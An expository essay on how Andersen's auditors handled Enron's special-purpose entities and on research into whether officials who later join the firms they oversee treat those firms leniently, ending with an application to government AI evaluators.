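Most of the disputes concerned special-purpose entities, which are companies or partnerships set up to hold particular assets or debts. According to *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), written by a committee of Enron's board, Enron could treat such an entity as separate and leave its debts off Enron's balance sheet only if an independent owner controlled the entity, invested an amount equal to at least 3% of the entity's assets, and kept that money at risk throughout.

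One entity, Chewco, bought a stake in an Enron partnership called JEDI for 383 million dollars in 1997, so its independent owners needed to have 11.49 million dollars, or 3%, at risk. The Texas State Board of Public Accountancy's *Petitioner's Amended Complaint* alleges that nearly all of this "equity" came from a bank, which required about 6.6 million dollars in reserves as security, and that JEDI supplied those reserves. On those figures, at most 4.9 million dollars, or 1.3%, was at risk. Chewco also failed the second condition, because an Enron employee controlled it. When Enron included Chewco and JEDI in its accounts in November 2001, its reported debt for 1997 rose by 711 million dollars.

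Four later entities, the Raptors, hid losses. A company can hedge an investment by paying someone else to bear the loss if its value falls. The Raptors promised to cover falls in Enron's investments, but they had mostly Enron's own stock to pay with. If an investment lost 100 million dollars, the accounts showed a matching 100 million owed by a Raptor, but Enron was in effect paying itself. "A hedge that does not transfer economic risk is not a real hedge," Powers and a fellow director wrote in a chapter reprinted in Baird and Picker's *Enron* (2002). The committee believed that transactions of this kind had raised Enron's reported earnings by almost 1 billion dollars in little more than a year.

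### What the standards group objected to

In May 1999 Benjamin Neuhausen, a member of the group, e-mailed Duncan about LJM1, a partnership that would trade with Enron and be managed by Enron's own chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow. "Setting aside the accounting", he wrote, the idea was terrible from a business point of view, with "conflicts of interest galore", and he wondered why any director would approve it. *Final Report of Neal Batson, Court-Appointed Examiner* (Batson, 2003), prepared for the bankruptcy court, accepts that accountants aren't responsible for a client's business decisions, but finds no evidence that Andersen told Enron how worried Andersen's staff were. Neuhausen had noticed perhaps the most dangerous feature of the arrangement, and he followed the conventions of his profession in treating it as separate from the accounting question.

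Carl Bass, a colleague in the same group, objected to the accounting itself. In December 1999 he wrote to his superior in Chicago about one transaction, saying he wasn't sure the other side knew "how much we cannot support this". In 2000 he questioned a 50 million dollar gain that Enron wanted to report on a video-on-demand venture with Blockbuster, but the audit team allowed it. He also disliked the Raptors, which, as he understood it, kept a 100 million dollar loss on an internet investment out of Enron's accounts. Fox News' *Andersen Whistleblower Was Removed* is based on these e-mails, which a House committee released in 2002.

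By early 2001 two of the Raptors owed Enron more than they could pay, by about $175 million in February and about $500 million in March. Enron would have had to deduct the shortfall from its earnings for the quarter. It proposed to use the gains of the two healthy Raptors to cover the losses of the other two. Neuhausen later testified that Bass and another colleague, John Stewart, had concluded that Enron would still need to report the entities separately under this plan, and that Duncan's team disregarded their advice. According to Fox News' *Andersen Partner Duncan Pushed the Rules*, Bass testified that the team then approved a different method and that he disagreed with that too.

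Some of the team's memos wrongly recorded that Bass supported aspects of the Raptors. The auditors who wrote the memos didn't correct them until the autumn of 2001, as Enron was collapsing. Before then, anyone who relied on the file would have thought the experts agreed.

Enron had already had Bass taken off the audit of one of its subsidiaries in 1999 because, by his account, it found him "too rule-oriented". In March 2001 Enron complained about him again, and the standards group removed him from Enron matters. A handwritten note by an Andersen executive reads "Client sees need to replace Carl". Duncan's lawyer said Enron's executives had taken their complaint to Duncan. Bass had never complained to Enron about the Raptors and didn't understand how it knew that anyone had consulted him. Presumably someone at Andersen had told Enron that he was causing the difficulty.

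Bass noticed the problem, identified it as an accounting error and reported it to his colleagues. His challenge failed because the people who controlled access to Enron's directors did not pass it on. An internal expert is a weak check if the audit team can ignore the expert's advice and the client can have the expert replaced.

### The meeting about keeping the client

On 5 February 2001, shortly before Enron's complaint, senior Andersen partners held a routine yearly review of whether to keep Enron as a client. Enron's fees to Andersen had risen from 26.5 million dollars in 1998 to 47.9 million in 2000, and a 1999 Andersen e-mail called it the firm's largest client "by a wide margin".

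An e-mail written the next day summarised the discussion. The partners thought fees could reach 100 million dollars a year and considered whether the fees alone might create a "perceived independence issue", the Los Angeles Times (2002) reported. They also discussed Fastow's conflict of interest and how much of Enron's income came from deals with his partnerships. They called some of Enron's earnings "intelligent gambling", according to CNNMoney (2002). Fox News (2015) reports that they concluded they could manage the risks, and they kept the client. Joseph Berardino, Andersen's chief executive, later said that everyone in the meeting had understood the risks.

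The partners reportedly also decided to suggest safeguards, such as a special committee of Enron's directors to check that the deals with Fastow's partnerships were fair. A week later Duncan and a colleague met the audit committee, the directors responsible for dealing with the auditor. The committee apparently also saw them without Enron's managers present and asked whether they had any concerns. Powers found no evidence that they raised any about the partnerships. According to the minutes, Duncan reported that Andersen had found no material weaknesses.

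A slide shown at the partners' internal meeting described the judgement needed to apply accounting rules to Enron's deals as "extreme", but the version for the audit committee changed this to "significant". Batson notes that Duncan may still have said "extreme" aloud.

Enron's directors had an obvious reason to remember being told nothing, and the Powers committee consisted of directors. It never got to interview Andersen's people. CNNMoney's *Enron scathed in report* (2002) quotes the committee's conclusion that Andersen "did not fulfill its professional responsibilities". In *Andersen Statement, 2 February 2002* (Andrews, 2002), Andersen dismissed the report as "nothing more than a self-review" meant to shield Enron's board. That was a fair complaint about Powers, but it carries less weight against Batson, who was appointed through the court process and had access to Andersen's documents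 and staff. Batson reached much the same view of what the auditors left out. He also found evidence that Enron's officers had hidden side agreements from Andersen, including guarantees that "at-risk" investors would get their money back, so some of what went wrong was Andersen's failure to notice.

### How an error becomes too small to count

Auditors can sign accounts that contain uncorrected errors if the errors are immaterial, meaning neither large nor important enough to influence a reasonable investor. To judge materiality, many auditors started from a rule of thumb such as 5% of profit. An auditor can therefore find an error and measure it correctly without being required by her profession to report it to the public.

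Andersen applied this rule to Enron's 1997 accounts. Its auditors proposed corrections worth $51 million, Enron declined to make them, and Andersen signed off on the accounts anyway. The corrections were almost half of the $105 million profit Enron reported that year. Berardino told Congress in December 2001 that 1997 had been an unusually poor year and that the team had compared the errors with "normalised" earnings. The errors were less than 8% of that figure.

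Comparing an error with a typical year's profit makes some sense, because otherwise a company that barely broke even would have to correct trivial mistakes. But it let the auditors choose between the actual year's profit and a typical year's, and they chose the figure that allowed them to sign. In 1999, SEC staff warned in Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99 against relying on percentages alone. A small error could still be material if, for instance, it hid a change in the trend of earnings or turned a loss into a profit.

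Andersen made a similar judgement about Enron's "prepay" deals, which brought in cash that was really borrowed. They supplied all $1.2 billion of Enron's operating cash flow in 1999 and $1.5 billion of the $4.8 billion in 2000. Before each year's accounts came out, Andersen suggested disclosing the deals' effect. Enron's managers refused, and Andersen decided that the accounts weren't materially misleading without the disclosure. Batson mainly criticises Andersen for never giving the audit committee the information it needed to decide, because he thinks the committee should have had that chance.

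The standards experts had also narrowed their own view of the job. In 1999 a colleague suggested that some accounting might conflict with the profession's basic concepts, including the principle that accounts should faithfully represent the substance of a deal. Stewart replied that the conceptual framework "has little to do with how we in practice respond" to daily questions. As Batson explains, those concepts had no formal place in the hierarchy of accounting rules. An auditor could therefore find that a set of accounts complied with the rules while suspecting that they gave a false picture. The professional-norms explanation is strongest here, because Stewart was no ally of Enron and would soon advise against it on the Raptors.

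### Did the partners calculate, or did they believe it?

Duncan's own position depended on the Enron account far more than Andersen's did. Enron brought in roughly half of one per cent of the firm's worldwide revenue of about 9 billion dollars, so by DeAngelo's reasoning the firm should have given up the account without much hesitation. The altered slide, the inaccurate memos and the removal of Bass are all consistent with Duncan knowingly protecting his position.

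On the other hand, people who knowingly help a fraud do not usually summarise their doubts in an e-mail. The partners discussed the right subjects and wrote them down, then persuaded themselves that the risks were manageable. The decision researchers George Loewenstein, Max Bazerman and Don Moore argue in "Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits" (2002) that most bad audits happen this way. They say that an auditor with a reason to prefer one answer will weigh ambiguous evidence in its favour and still believe she is being objective.

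The idea draws on experiments about lawsuits. In "Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining" (1995), Loewenstein, Linda Babcock and two colleagues gave pairs of students the evidence from a real collision between a car and a motorcycle. One student in each pair played the injured motorcyclist, who was claiming $100,000, and the other played the driver. Before they bargained, each privately guessed how much a judge had awarded and earned a cash bonus if the guess was within $5,000. Despite this incentive to be accurate, the motorcyclists' guesses averaged $18,555 higher than the drivers', and 28% of pairs failed to settle.

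Other pairs read the same evidence before learning their roles. Their guesses differed by only $6,936, and 6% of these pairs failed to settle. The role therefore seems to affect people mainly while they are taking in the evidence, and an auditor knows who her client is before she starts reading.

The 2002 article describes two further studies of auditing. In one, participants acted as auditors and valued a fictional company for either its buyer or its seller. They then gave a private estimate, and were paid more the closer it came to the view of impartial experts. The private estimates of the seller's auditors averaged 30% higher than those of the buyer's auditors. In the other study, practising auditors judged five ambiguous accounting cases. They were about 30% more likely to accept a company's accounting if the researchers had asked them to imagine the company had hired them.

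Moore, Philip Tetlock, Lloyd Tanlu and Bazerman called the slow version of this process "moral seduction" in "Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence" (2006), a theoretical paper that reports no new experiment. They argue that an auditor rarely faces one clear decision to betray the public. She accepts something slightly doubtful this year, and it becomes the standard of comparison for next year, when refusing would also mean admitting that she was wrong before. Threats of punishment do little to prevent this, because she doesn't think she is doing anything punishable. The argument implies that the remedy is to remove the conflict of interest, for example by stopping clients from dismissing their auditors, or auditors from selling their clients other work.

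There are good reasons to doubt that these experiments describe real audits. The students in the lawsuit study were advocates, whereas auditors are trained to be sceptical of their clients. The practising auditors answered questions about imaginary clients, with no colleague to review their answers and no risk of a lawsuit. In "An Experimental Investigation of Self-Serving Biases in an Auditing Trust Game" (2002), the accounting researcher Ronald King had students play managers and auditors. Friendly but empty messages from managers made the auditors trust them too much. The effect disappeared when the auditors belonged to a group whose members put pressure on one another, roughly as members of a profession are supposed to do.

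Andersen's standards experts were such a group, and they did see the problems more clearly than Duncan's team. That fits the theory of unconscious bias, because they were further from the client. But the theory can excuse only so much, because the team had been told plainly that the Raptor plan broke the rules and could no longer have overlooked the point. It could still have discounted the warning because it came from Bass, who noticed that people were accusing him of a "caustic and inappropriate slant" against Enron. Bias explains that dismissal quite well. It explains less well why memos attributed the opposite opinion to him, unless the people who wrote them simply misunderstood him.

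Before he objected to Enron's accounting, Bass had himself helped to audit JEDI and another part of Enron's business for 1997 and 1998, and he and his colleagues missed the defects in Chewco. Thomas Bauer, the partner on one of those audits, wrote a memo supporting Andersen's claim that Enron had withheld the crucial documents, but the Los Angeles Times (2002) said the memo fell well short of absolving the firm. A panel of Texas judges found that Bass and Bauer had made serious mistakes of professional judgement but recommended letting them keep practising. The state accounting board revoked their licences anyway in June 2008.

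CBS News' *Accountants, Texas Board Still At Odds Over Enron* quotes a retired accounting professor as saying, "Instead of punishing Carl Bass, he should be given a medal." The SEC never disciplined Bass. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Texas court rejects accountants' open meetings act claims* reports that a trial judge threw out the Texas board's revocations because of how the board had deliberated, but an appeals court reversed her and sent the accountants' remaining claims back. Bass's case can only suggest that moving from an audit team to the standards group helped him see more, because he also had different transactions in front of him and possibly more complete documents.

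### Do important clients get softer audits?

Most American studies from around the time of the scandal did not find the pattern that Enron suggests, that auditors are more lenient with clients that bring in more money. J. Kenneth Reynolds and Jere Francis, in "Does Size Matter?" (2001), measured how large each client was for the local office that audited it, since a client that hardly matters to a worldwide firm can dominate one office. They looked at accruals, the parts of reported profit that depend on estimates rather than cash received, which managers can inflate. By this measure, the biggest audit firms were stricter with their larger clients. Their explanation is that a failed audit of a large company does more damage to the auditor's reputation.

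Research on consulting fees is more divided. Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson reported in 2002 that companies that bought more non-audit services from their auditors managed their earnings more, but other researchers soon disputed their methods. That same year, Mark DeFond and two colleagues studied financially distressed companies and found no sign that higher fees made auditors less likely to warn that a company might not survive.

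These null results do not clear Andersen. Accruals are a crude measure of leniency, and regulators, lenders and journalists also watch the clients large enough to matter to an auditor. The average effect across thousands of companies can be close to zero even if a few auditors are very lenient. But the studies are evidence against the claim that a large fee usually buys a lenient opinion.

The link appears more clearly when researchers look at individual partners. Shimin Chen, Sunny Sun and Donghui Wu did this in a 2010 study of China, where partners sign audit reports by name. They found that, between 1995 and 2000, partners were less likely to qualify the accounts of clients who mattered more to their own portfolio. The tendency fell markedly from 2001 to 2004, after China had strengthened its rules and penalties. In an experiment with American audit partners, published in 1994, Greg Trompeter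 found that those whose pay depended more closely on keeping their own clients were less likely to make a client reduce its reported income. Neither study identifies what the partners believed, but both suggest looking for the incentive in a partner's own pay and prospects rather than the firm's overall finances. They suggest that Duncan's pay and prospects would explain more about the Enron audit than Andersen's revenue does.

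### Sarbanes-Oxley and the inspection of auditors

By the time Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, a jury had convicted Andersen of obstructing justice. The conviction concerned the destruction of Enron documents, not the audits. The Supreme Court overturned it in 2005, too late to save the firm.

Several provisions deal with weaknesses that had appeared at Enron:

- The audit committee, made up of independent directors, hires, pays and oversees the auditor. Before, executives often did so in practice.
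- Auditors may not sell their audit clients a list of other services, including bookkeeping and the design of financial systems.
- The lead partner must leave an account after five years.
- The auditor must tell the audit committee which alternative accounting treatments it discussed with management and which one it preferred.

The last of these is the one Bass could have used. It requires the auditor to report a disagreement with management, whatever the partner in charge would like. But it still depends on which treatment the firm decides it prefers, and Duncan's team had settled that by ignoring the firm's experts. The audited company also still pays the auditor.

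The Act ended the American audit profession's long practice of policing its own audits of listed companies. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets auditing standards and can punish firms. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors pick audits, often risky ones, and go through the working papers to see whether the auditor had enough evidence to sign.

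Inspectors found that the auditor lacked sufficient evidence in 46% of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Among the four largest firms, the figure fell from 26% to 20%. These rates don't measure the share of false accounts, since an auditor may sign correct accounts on weak evidence and the inspectors don't choose audits at random. The public also sees only part of the results, because the law keeps criticism of a firm's quality control system confidential if the firm fixes the problem within a year.

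It is hard to establish whether inspection improves audits in the United States, because it reached every auditor of listed companies there. In a 2016 paper, Phillip Lamoreaux used a better comparison from abroad. Foreign companies listed on American exchanges need auditors registered with the PCAOB, but some countries, including China, refused to let its inspectors in. Auditors who were open to inspection issued more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' internal controls than auditors whose governments kept the inspectors out. There was no such difference before inspections began. This is fairly good evidence that auditors challenge their clients more when they expect their own work to be checked, as seems to have happened in Gujarat. It doesn't show how much of the effect comes from fear of a penalty and how much from learning what inspectors regard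 as a proper audit.

The PCAOB's position has weakened. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished it and moved its work to the SEC. The Senate dropped the clause after its parliamentarian ruled that it didn't belong in a budget bill of that kind. The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, left in July 2025 at the request of the SEC's new chairman. The PCAOB was still separate from the SEC at the start of 2026, and in January the SEC named Demetrios Logothetis, a retired partner at the accounting firm EY, to lead it.

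## Officials and analysts who later join the firms they judged

Logothetis spent his career at one of the firms his new agency inspects. Officials also move the other way, from an overseer to the firms it oversees or to those firms' lawyers and bankers. The new job usually pays much more, so an official who hopes for one may treat a firm differently long before she leaves. Studies of patents, credit ratings, securities law and banking have found signs of both leniency and strictness.

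### A future job as a bribe or as a prize

In the leniency theory, the job is a delayed payment for going easy on the firm. A firm can't safely hand an official cash, but it can later hire her at a higher wage than she could get elsewhere, which Brezis and Weiss call an implicit bribe. Her government salary doesn't influence her in this way because she receives it whatever she decides. But the firm could decline to hire her once she has signed off, so she has to trust it. De Chiara and his co-author argue that an open revolving door solves this problem, because each time a firm hires a lenient official, other officials can see that it rewards leniency.

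In the opposing theory, the industry job is a reward for good work. Che (1995), in *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion*, gives two reasons why an official who wants to join the industry might regulate it better. The expertise that makes her attractive to a firm also helps her do her present job, and she may be tougher on firms to show them how capable she is. Che also argues that an official who hopes to sell her silence monitors more closely, because she first has to find something worth hiding. Some of these attempted bargains fail, and the government then benefits from the extra monitoring.

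Economists often cite Salant's *Behind the Revolving Door* (1995) alongside Che's article from the same journal issue, but Salant's main result concerns investment by firms. The paper models a repeated game between regulators and the managers of a public utility. A utility may hesitate to build a power station if it expects officials to cut its prices once the money is spent. Salant finds that firms have very little incentive to invest when managers and regulators serve limited terms that begin and end together. Staggered terms and later jobs in the industry can strengthen that incentive, because each side can respond to what the other did in the past. This is an argument for the revolving door, but it doesn't imply that officials will be stricter.

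The two theories have more in common than they seem to. In an early draft of a study of credit analysts, Kempf (2017), in *The Job Rating Game*, set out a simple model of the second one. An analyst chooses how hard to work, and a bank hires her if her observed accuracy is high enough. Her best choice satisfies

extra cost of effort = extra chance of being hired × gain from being hired

Suppose an official or analyst would gain 2 million dollars over her career by moving to a bank she judges, and a month of careful work raises her chance of an offer by 2 percentage points. That work is worth 40,000 dollars to her, even if her current employer pays nothing for it. Going easy on the bank would be worth the same amount if it also raised her chance by 2 points. A larger pay gap strengthens both incentives, so predicting which way she will lean requires knowing what the bank rewards when it hires.

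### Telling favours from skill

If firms pay for favours, an official should be unusually lenient only towards the firm that later hires her. If they pay for skill, her work should be better on all her cases. To tell which is true, a researcher needs records of who made each decision and where she worked next, covering her decisions about many firms. The researcher also needs independent evidence of what the right decision was, because a firm that was treated leniently may have deserved it.

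Researchers can draw the wrong conclusions even from good records. The most capable officials may be the most likely to leave, in which case they would have done better work even without the hope of a new job. An official may also approve a firm's work on its merits and later apply there because the work impressed her. Approvals and job offers would then be correlated even though nobody had done a favour.

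### Patent examiners and the law firms that hire them

Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, used records that deal with most of these problems. They linked about 1.02 million US Patent and Trademark Office applications to the examiner who decided each one, then looked for those examiners in later lists of licensed patent practitioners. Examiners who later became practitioners had handled 7% of the applications.

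The future employers are law firms, which write and file applications for inventors. An examiner can hardly miss which firm she is dealing with, because the cover sheet on the patent office's letters gives little besides the firm's name and her own. In the examples that Tabakovic and Wollmann reproduce, including one from Google's 1998 application for its search algorithm, the sheet doesn't name the inventor's company. Supervisors have to review each decision but are too busy to do much more than approve it. After two years an examiner typically earns between $75,000 and $104,000, while a patent attorney can start on as much as $160,000.

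Their model of an examiner's decision is short:

protection granted = θ × wish to work for the firm + protection the examiner thinks it deserves

Researchers tested whether patent examiners grant more patents to firms they hope to work for. Because they couldn't observe those hopes directly, they compared each examiner's decisions about the firm that eventually hired her with her decisions about other firms, accounting for differences in the quality of firms' applications. Examiners were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points more likely to grant a patent to a future employer, against an overall grant rate of 63%. Comparing only firms' raw grant rates could have missed this difference, because Finnegan Henderson, the law firm that hired the most examiners (48), had a grant rate of only 54%.

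Examiners could not have produced this result by picking out easy applications from firms they liked, because the office assigns applications more or less at random within each specialised unit. The harder objection is that they might have come to admire certain firms for good reasons. Tabakovic and Wollmann tested it in several ways:

- **Other possible employers.** Examiners were also 4.2 to 7.5 points more likely to grant patents to firms in the same postal district as their future employer, where they might equally have found work.
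- **The job market.** The advantage for future employers averaged 7.4 points in years when private employment grew slowly and 16 points in years when it grew strongly.
- **Old colleges.** People often look for work near where they studied, and examiners chose their colleges before they saw any applications. Those who later left for law firms granted more patents to firms near their old college. Examiners who stayed at the office showed no such pattern.
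- **Quality.** Later patents cited the ones granted to future employers 21% to 27% less often, which suggests that examiners had let weaker inventions through.

Leniency also affected how much each patent covered. Examiners usually make applicants narrow a claim by adding qualifying words. The shortest independent claim grew by about 65 words on average, but by 11.5 to 13.9 fewer when the applicant's law firm later hired the examiner. Nearly any application can succeed if the applicant narrows it enough, so an examiner can be generous by requiring less narrowing, without approving anything plainly unreasonable.

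None of this requires an explicit deal, and Tabakovic and Wollmann note that a social norm would produce the same patterns in the data as a tacit bargain. The job-market result helps distinguish the two. If examiners were lenient because they had slowly come to share the outlook of the attorneys they dealt with, their leniency shouldn't rise and fall with the number of vacancies. It does, which is good evidence for the career-incentive account, though the comparison rests on only sixteen yearly estimates.

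The study also contains some evidence for the other theory. Overall, patents granted by examiners who later left attracted 6% to 9% more citations than those granted by their colleagues. These examiners may have been better in general but done worse work when a possible employer was involved.

### Credit analysts who join companies and banks

Credit rating agencies grade the risk that a borrower will fail to repay, and their analysts often leave to work for the companies they rate. The New Republic's *Why Credit Rating Agencies Go Easy* reports that between January 2006 and the early 2010s, 82 analysts from Moody's, 24 from Fitch and 23 from Standard & Poor's joined companies they had helped to rate. The article says the 82 were 7.5% of Moody's analysts, but it divides several years of departures by the number of analysts on a single date, so the yearly rate was much lower.

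Several agencies usually rate the same large company, so researchers can compare an analyst's rating with those of other agencies. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, found that an analyst's rating of a future employer rose relative to other agencies' ratings as the analyst's move there approached. They found no sign that the same analysts inflated their ratings of other companies, and market prices suggested that the inflated ratings had become less informative. The leniency theory predicts this pattern, but the effect is modest. Tabakovic and Wollmann put it at roughly 10% of a standard deviation in the ratings.

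Investment banks that put together and sell complicated bundles of loans like to hire analysts who understand how rating agencies assess these products. In *The Job Rating Game*, Kempf (2019) followed 245 Moody's analysts who had worked on 24,406 ratings of such products between 2000 and 2009. Of these, 27% went to work for a prestigious investment bank whose deals Moody's rated, and 13% went to work for one whose deals they had rated personally.

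Kempf could measure accuracy because a separate team at Moody's monitored the products after the first rating and corrected the rating when necessary. An analyst whose ratings needed few corrections had probably judged the risk well. Among analysts who rated the same kind of product at the same time, those who were one standard deviation more accurate were 78% more likely to get a job at such a bank, with a chance of about 12.5% instead of about 7%. The result held when she measured accuracy by investors' losses, which no one at Moody's could adjust.

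Banks might hire accurate analysts simply because they are clever. To test whether the prospect of a job made analysts work harder, Kempf looked for times when their chances of being hired changed for reasons outside their control. This happened when banks suddenly needed more staff, or when an analyst's contemporaries at Moody's who rated other products began leaving for banks. Using these two methods, Kempf found that an increase of one standard deviation in an analyst's chance of being hired improved the accuracy of their ratings by 38% to 44%.

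But Kempf also found that banks rewarded favours. Optimism about a particular bank's deal made that bank more likely to hire the analyst, although optimism in general didn't help analysts get a job. Accuracy probably mattered more overall because, according to Kempf's earlier draft, analysts were almost four times as likely to get their next job at a bank whose products they were not rating at the time, and that bank would have had no reason to reward flattery of another.

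The agencies gave high grades to many loan products that collapsed in the financial crisis, which makes it hard to praise the accuracy of these ratings. Kempf concludes that the revolving door was unlikely to have been a major cause. The comparison between colleagues supports the narrower claim that analysts on their way to a bank rated more accurately than those who stayed. It would not reveal an effect if the hope of a job had made everyone who rated a product equally generous. The tests of timing partly answer this objection, because accuracy rose when jobs became easier to get.

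### Securities lawyers and bank supervisors

The law firms that might hire the SEC's trial lawyers defend companies against the SEC. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounts between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the period, 58% were still at the SEC, 31% had left for private law firms and 11% had gone elsewhere.

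Almost all of these SEC cases end in a settlement, so wins and losses are a poor measure of a lawyer's effort. The researchers instead looked at how much money the SEC obtained, whether prosecutors also brought criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally. Charging the chief executive is a fair test of a lawyer's courage, because it antagonises an influential person who will probably fight back.

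SEC lawyers who left for private practice had obtained more money in cases that involved damages, but otherwise their results resembled those of their colleagues. The difference was clearer among those who joined firms that specialised in defending clients against the SEC. These firms had the most to gain from lenient officials, but they hired lawyers who had been tougher. Compared with lawyers who joined a typical firm, those who joined a firm at the 75th percentile of specialisation had obtained 28% higher damages, and their cases were 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to include a charge against the chief executive.

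deHaan and colleagues argue that talent alone doesn't explain this, because the best lawyers who left for other firms should then have had tougher records too. But specialist firms may simply be better at recognising a good SEC lawyer. The researchers also suggest that the difference between talent and effort hardly matters for policy, since the public gets a tough lawyer either way. However, it does matter when considering a ban on these moves. A ban would weaken enforcement at once if the prospect of a job makes lawyers work harder, but only gradually, through recruitment, if that prospect just attracts good lawyers to the SEC.

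Some of their results fit the leniency theory. On some measures, enforcement was weaker when lawyers who later joined specialist firms worked in Washington, near senior officials, or when the firms they joined had many former SEC staff. Connections may be worth more than a reputation for toughness in those cases. The published version, *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015), also reports both exceptions.

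The study's main weakness is that it examines only what happens after the SEC files a case. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer would do better to prevent the case from being filed, and the SEC doesn't publish the names of those it investigated but didn't charge. An investigator at the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, made this point in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*. His group had found former SEC employees contacting current ones long before any litigation. deHaan and colleagues tried to address this problem by examining cases with heavy press coverage, which the SEC could hardly have dropped. If lawyers had been doing favours by dropping cases, the SEC should have been more lenient in these well-known ones. It was not, but this is indirect evidence.

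The same data allow a rare test of professional norms, because some lawyers had come to the SEC from private law firms, where they might have learned to see accusations from the defence's side. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) cites Randall and Thomas (2019), who warn that the revolving door may expose the SEC to such cultural biases through its division heads. Among trial lawyers, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between those from private practice and the rest. However, the sample was small, with 195 lawyer-case pairings, and trial lawyers have less influence over an agency's outlook than division heads do.

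Studies of banking have used larger samples but less detail. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) used the online CVs of more than 35,000 current and former American bank regulators. On his blog, the economist Cochrane (2014) reads one of its charts as showing that about 10% of the sample moved between regulators and industry, in either direction, each year.

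Lucca and colleagues compared these flows with how actively regulators in each state punished banks. More people both joined and left the regulators when enforcement was intense, whereas we would expect departures to be most common under light enforcement if banks mainly rewarded lenient officials. The researchers think officials gain knowledge of the rules that is worth more to banks when enforcement is strict. If that is right, officials may have a personal reason to prefer complicated rules, which make their knowledge more valuable.

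This is good evidence against the idea that leniency drives most job moves. It is much weaker evidence about individual conduct, because a count of people changing jobs does not show how any of them had treated a future employer. A bank under investigation might also want a former official for her friends at the agency rather than her knowledge.

### Why the studies disagree

Kempf noticed in her earlier draft that the results depend on whether researchers looked at direct dealings between officials and their future employers. Those who did tend to find favours, while those who looked at officials' careers in general tend to find that employers value skill or strictness.

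| Study | People who did the judging | Later employer | Dealings with that employer | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabakovic and Wollmann | Patent examiners | Law firms that file patents | Direct, on applications | More patents for the future employer |
| Cornaggia and colleagues | Credit analysts | Companies they rated | Direct, on ratings | Higher ratings for the future employer only |
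| Kempf | Analysts of loan products | Investment banks | Direct for some | Banks hire the accurate, and also those kind to their own deals |
| deHaan and colleagues | SEC trial lawyers | Law firms | Not required by the main test | Tougher outcomes from lawyers who join specialists |
| Lucca and colleagues | Bank supervisors | Private sector | Not observed | More moves when enforcement is intense |

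The two groups of studies are therefore compatible. An official may build a general reputation for skill and still favor the one firm she hopes to join. Kempf found roughly this pattern at Moody's, and the citation figures suggest it among patent examiners. The favoritism does more harm when possible employers make up a larger share of her work. At Moody's that share was small enough for accuracy to be the better strategy, but in the patent office, firms that hired at least one examiner filed nearly 30% of the applications.

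Employers can reward good work only if they can recognise it. A bank can see which analysts' ratings needed correcting, and a defence firm deals directly with SEC lawyers. Researchers also need to recognise good work, which is harder with public officials because, as Kempf points out, nobody knows how harsh a lawyer or regulator ought to be. A 28% increase in damages may mean excellent enforcement or excessive punishment. Only the studies of credit ratings and patents have measures of quality that partly separate skill from strictness.

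### Government AI evaluators

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models that developers agree to share, and neither can block a release. The EU AI Office can legally require developers to provide information, and the European Commission, which it is part of, can fine them.

Several senior staff at the institutes came from AI developers. Geoffrey Irving had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became the British institute's chief scientist, and Jade Leung, who became its chief technology officer, had worked on governance at OpenAI. Paul Christiano had led a research team at OpenAI before he became head of AI safety in 2024 at the American institute, then called the US AI Safety Institute. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, moved in the opposite direction. She left in early 2025 and joined Anthropic, whose Claude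 3.5 Sonnet model the institute had tested a few months before. This move alone is not evidence that anyone went easy on Anthropic. The first head of the EU AI Office, Lucilla Sioli, was a long-serving Commission official.

Developers pay much more than governments. The main American federal pay scale ends just below 200,000 dollars a year, and the British institute has advertised technical posts at up to about 145,000 pounds. Developers have advertised research posts at more than 300,000 dollars, not counting shares. Governments may therefore struggle to keep staff, as bank regulators already do. Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports that 88% of the Americans who started working in bank regulation in 1988 were still there three years later, compared with 64% of those who started in 2008. The most educated tended to leave soonest.

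General rules for public servants cover all three bodies, but they mostly restrict what people do in a new job rather than whether they may take it:

- **United States.** Federal law permanently bars former officials from representing a new employer before the government on a specific matter they worked on personally. Senior officials may not lobby their old agency for a year. An official who is negotiating for a job must also stay out of matters that affect the prospective employer's finances.
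- **United Kingdom.** The government can delay a senior civil servant's new job or attach conditions to it for up to two years after she leaves.
- **European Union.** Staff must report new jobs for two years after leaving. The Commission can forbid a job that relates to their last three years of work and could conflict with its interests.

Kempf suggests banning analysts only from joining firms they have recently rated, because a broader ban would do more to weaken their incentive to work well. De Chiara and his co-author also think a blanket ban is usually a mistake, and would decide whether an official may take the job based on what the official had reported. Kempf's ban makes sense when there are dozens of possible employers, but only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. An experienced evaluator may have tested models from most of them, so banning her from firms she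 has recently judged would be close to banning her from joining any developer.

The small number of developers also makes it harder to apply the earlier findings. A Moody's analyst could impress employers across the market with her accuracy and had little to gain from flattering any one bank. An AI evaluator's potential employers are largely the firms she judges, so the same few firms can reward her for skill or for favours. Developers need people who can find flaws, so they may well want to hire the evaluator who found the worst one in their model. They may be less keen if she told the public about it. If so, the prospect of a job would encourage evaluators to find problems but discourage them from publishing them.

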